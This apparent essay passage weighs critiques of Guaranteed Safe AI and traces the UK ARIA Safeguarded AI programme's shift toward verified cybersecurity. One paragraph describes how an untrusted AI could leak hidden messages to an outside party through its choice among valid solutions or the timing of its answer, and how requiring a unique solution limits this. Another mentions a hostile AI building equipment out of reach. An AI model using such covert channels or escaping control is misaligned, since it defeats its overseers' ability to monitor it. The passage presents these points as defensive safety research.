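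Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a safety proof doesn't need a precise prediction. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. That requires modelling how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the cell's surface, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, so it over-approximates the danger, as a loose environment model does.

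This is a good answer to the demand for a simulation of the whole body, but the simpler model still has to be right. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that biologists do not know what much of human DNA and RNA does, and that a model of this kind would need quantum chemistry far beyond current methods. The test also covers only one route to harm. Dickson points out that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, so the sequence would not need a viral protein to enter the cell.

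A narrower specification avoids much of the biology. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If these are on a list, the machine only has to compare sequences, and the proof does not depend on how a virus affects the body. But the proof does not cover new pathogens that are not on the list. Elsewhere in their paper, they propose to verify that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a limit, which is the version Dickson attacks.

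### Unknown software as an environment

The difficulty arises in software as well as in physics and biology. A commenter on Dickson's essay asks how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. A series of ordinary requests, each harmless on its own, might be enough to trigger the bug. A proof that rules this out would need the code of every server the program might contact. A guard on tool calls has the same problem, since it can correctly allow each request and still let the agent crash someone else's server.

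Omohundro replied in the same discussion that the aim is to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI. This problem is much easier, because a server's owner has its code and can try to prove that it withstands every possible sequence of requests. The AI is part of the environment, and the proof can leave its behavior completely unrestricted, as in the verification of a cache protocol.

However, verified infrastructure protects only what it includes. Another participant objected that a hostile AI could build its own equipment somewhere out of reach. Omohundro agreed that hidden AI systems could be a huge problem and expected the risk to be greatest in the years before everything runs on proven infrastructure.

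### Weaker guarantees and narrower tasks

Dickson says the proposals promise failure rates of zero, whereas engineers can usually offer only estimates. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues include such limits in their definition. But these limits depend on the probabilities in the model, so they can be far too low if the model omits a condition such as fog.

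Ammann also accepts that the approach does not suit every use of AI. It works best where the science is well understood and individual choices do not matter much, as in running an electricity grid or a supply chain. Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe.

Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted, argues that this concession creates a new problem, because advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility but to powerful general AI when they explain why the method matters. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the whole programme "vaporware", asks for a working demonstration, and adds that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That last claim goes too far, since a guarantee that depends on assumptions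 is more useful when monitoring checks them.

Ammann suggests a way to limit the hidden messages that an untrusted AI could send through its choice of solution, a channel that most specifications would miss. If 1,024 different timetables would satisfy a specification, the AI could pass on 10 bits by choosing among them. If the verifier also requires a proof that the solution is unique, the AI can only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Operators would also have to control when the answer arrives, because its timing could carry a message too.

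A customer may also be unable to tell whether a proof describes the machine they are using. Dickson points out that the machine's circuits might contain a defect or a hidden back door, and that a chatbot runs on computers its users never see. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods to link a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that these methods require hardware that is safe from tampering.

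### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier that approves its outputs.

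In November 2025 the programme cancelled its plan to train specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the training went to software tools for modelling and proof.

The programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the physical projects were meant to show a safer way to provide access to AI than a general chat service. The plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA concluded had turned out to be false. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser.

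In the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. Its tools should let many AI agents build models and proofs together in a common language that can combine physical processes, chance and unknown behaviour. Ammann expects people to spend more of their time checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, so some of the tools are meant to expose hidden assumptions and find counterexamples.

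The results on physical systems are preliminary. ARIA highlights SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. The team is working with companies to build and test AI systems. This groundwork is useful but not yet the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for.

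ARIA says it changed course because of the speed of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that physical modelling failed. But the programme will now do less to test Dickson's objection. Cybersecurity is also better suited to proof, as the database server example shows. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires.

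One precedent is HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. ARIA now wants to find out whether AI can make such work fast and cheap enough for wide use. According to its *Funding opportunities*, ARIA is offering £20 million in total, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each of three to six teams that build security software with machine-checked proofs. Other teams will then attack the software, which can reveal channels that the proofs left out. The call was still open in autumn 2026, with proposals due by 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.
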